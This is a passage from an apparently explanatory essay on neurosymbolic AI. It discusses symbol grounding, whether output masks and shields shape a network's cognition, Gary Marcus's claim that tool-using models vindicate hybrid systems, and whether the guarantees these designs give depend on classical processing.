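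By definition, the classical part responds to the form of its symbols, so it runs identically whatever "pedestrian" refers to. In 1990 Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem. He compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more symbols. He suggested that neural networks could connect the basic symbols to the things they name. Systems such as DeepProbLog do this, but training can connect a symbol to the wrong thing, as happens in their reasoning shortcuts.

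The boundaries in Kautz's taxonomy are disputed. Slides from Arizona State University (2022) suggest that type 6, which puts symbolic reasoning inside a neural engine, may be only a special case of type 3, and that using symbolic knowledge just to generate training examples may not count as neurosymbolic.

### The spelling checker and the writer

On one view, a mask or shield is not part of a system's cognition, because it changes only the output, after the cognition has happened. Similarly, a spelling checker can remove every misspelling from a letter without teaching the writer to spell. The best argument for this view is that the network's parameters are the same with the filter on or off, so it computes the same scores given the same text so far. The network still lacks any ability it lacked without the filter, such as telling who loves whom.

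The analogy is imperfect because a spelling checker usually works on finished words, while a mask acts as the text is being written. Each token that passes the mask becomes part of the input for the next step, so the mask affects later computation too. In Tuccio and colleagues' example, the forced choice of "real" led to "real disaster". A mask is more like an editor who strikes out words as the writer produces them. Filters used in training also affect the model's parameters.

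A defender can accept all this and reply that an editor who strikes out a writer's words changes the writer's thoughts but not the kind of mind the writer has. That answer is convincing for filters added after training. For filters used in training, whether the network's internal processing comes to resemble rule-following is an empirical question. Konathala and colleagues' test on Warcraft maps suggests that the network doesn't learn the rule and relies on the layer to enforce it.

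### The whole system as the unit

Others would count the network and the symbolic component as one system. Users interact only with the combined system, and a bank that deploys a refund agent is responsible for what the agent does with the symbolic component attached. Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition also leaves room for this view, because it allows a classical machine to have either a central executive or many processors that exchange messages, as long as symbol structures help to cause the behaviour. By that standard, the combined system contains classical processing.

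If a symbolic component is enough to make a whole system classical, almost anything qualifies. A thermostat program that calls a neural network to forecast the weather contains an if-then rule, and so does every web server that hosts a chatbot. A more informative version of this view has to specify which behaviour the symbols explain. In masked JSON, they explain the position of every brace but not the age in the "age" field. In a digit-addition system, they explain why the sum matches the digits the system read, but not why it read a 3 as a 1. Both systems are partly classical, and identifying which part is classical is more informative than applying the label to the whole system.

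### Do tool-using models vindicate the symbolic side?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for combining neural networks with symbols, draws a stronger conclusion from language models that run code. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025) lists three things he thinks intelligence needs: operations over variables, as in y = 3x + 2; structured representations that distinguish "horse rides astronaut" from "astronaut rides horse"; and a way to distinguish individuals from kinds. Ordinary programs have all three, so a language model that calls a Python interpreter gains access to them. Marcus cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that combining a language model with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic.

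Marcus's evidence is that models do better with tools. Researchers at Apple found that without code, models failed to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks, and another group got much better results by letting models write a program. The shortest solution for eight disks has 255 moves, and a network that writes them out can make a mistake at any one. A program of a few lines generates them all by repeating one rule. Marcus also points to the launch of the model Grok 4, where tools greatly raised its score on a hard benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam.

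Marcus extended the claim in 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* describes the agent's kernel as largely one if-then conditional, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, inside a deterministic loop. He concludes that the agent is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he reports that a hybrid system for robot planning used nearly a hundred times less energy, but cautions that the approach is only a starting point and that this system was built for one purpose.

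Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning should be kept as one tool among many, so a commenter in an online discussion, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, was unfair to call the 2025 essay a surrender. The commenter argued that if giving a model a Python interpreter counts as a win for Marcus, the large AI companies have been winning since 2022. Some of Marcus's opponents rejected hybrids outright. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared them in 2018 to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. Marcus's position has therefore gained support as a claim about engineering.

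Others still expect learning to work better than hand-built symbolic methods. According to *Scientific American*, Yann LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told *Nature* that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Tool use only partly contradicts Sutton, because engineers built the interpreter by hand, but the model learned to write the programs, and nobody hand-crafted the rule for the Tower of Hanoi.

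We can conclude much less about cognition from the evidence. When a model writes a correct program and Python runs it, symbols cause the answer, as in the digit-addition system, but they do so inside Python. An accountant who uses a calculator gets exact sums, but that doesn't show that the accountant's own arithmetic works like the calculator's. Testing the claim about Claude Code would also require running the same language model with and without the symbolic kernel, and then different models with the same kernel. Counting the branches in the kernel shows that it is symbolic, but not how much of the agent's success it explains.

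### Whether the guarantees depend on the verdict

A third position is that whether the system's cognition is classical has no bearing on its reliability. A simple argument for this is that the proofs behind masks and shields, like Moon and Varshney's proof for agent software, do not depend on how the network works. The table applies two tests to each design, assuming that the filter is complete and the safety model is true.

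| Design | Engineer deletes the rule after training | Engineer replaces the network with random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Logical loss | nothing changes | output often breaks the rule |
| Masked decoding | invalid text becomes possible | valid text without sense |
| Shield | unsafe actions become possible | safe but aimless actions |
| Inference over concepts | the system has no way to reach an answer | answer follows from random concepts |

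In the last three rows, the rule still holds when the network contributes only noise, so the guarantee cannot depend on the network's cognition, classical or otherwise. The shield's table of moves never breaks its rule, though it is hardly classical. Classical processing also doesn't guarantee that a rule holds. A rule-based program for approving refunds would be classical throughout, but if its programmers forgot the limit of 100 euros, it would break that limit whenever the occasion arose.

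The strongest reply is that reliability involves more than satisfying the written rule. Systematicity is a claim about untested cases, and anyone who trusts a system in new situations needs a reason to expect that if it can handle some cases, it can handle related ones. A rule that computes the answer provides that reason for one step, so the causal role of the symbols matters for accuracy when data change, as in the continual-learning test. Accuracy is still not guaranteed, because the concepts come from a learned network.

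An output filter cannot enforce requirements about how a system reaches a decision. Suppose a lender must not let nationality influence its loans. Both "approve" and "refuse" are permitted outputs for any applicant, so a filter that checks each decision separately will never find a violation. If the system computes every decision only from three predicted concepts, such as income, debt and missed payments, two applicants with the same predicted values will always get the same decision.

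That guarantee holds because information reaches the decision only through the three concepts. It would also hold if a small neural network, rather than a logical rule, turned the concepts into a decision, so it does not require classical processing either. The guarantee does not cover how the concepts are predicted. If the first network has learned to predict more missed payments for applicants of one nationality, nationality still influences the loan decision, even though every step after the prediction follows the rule.
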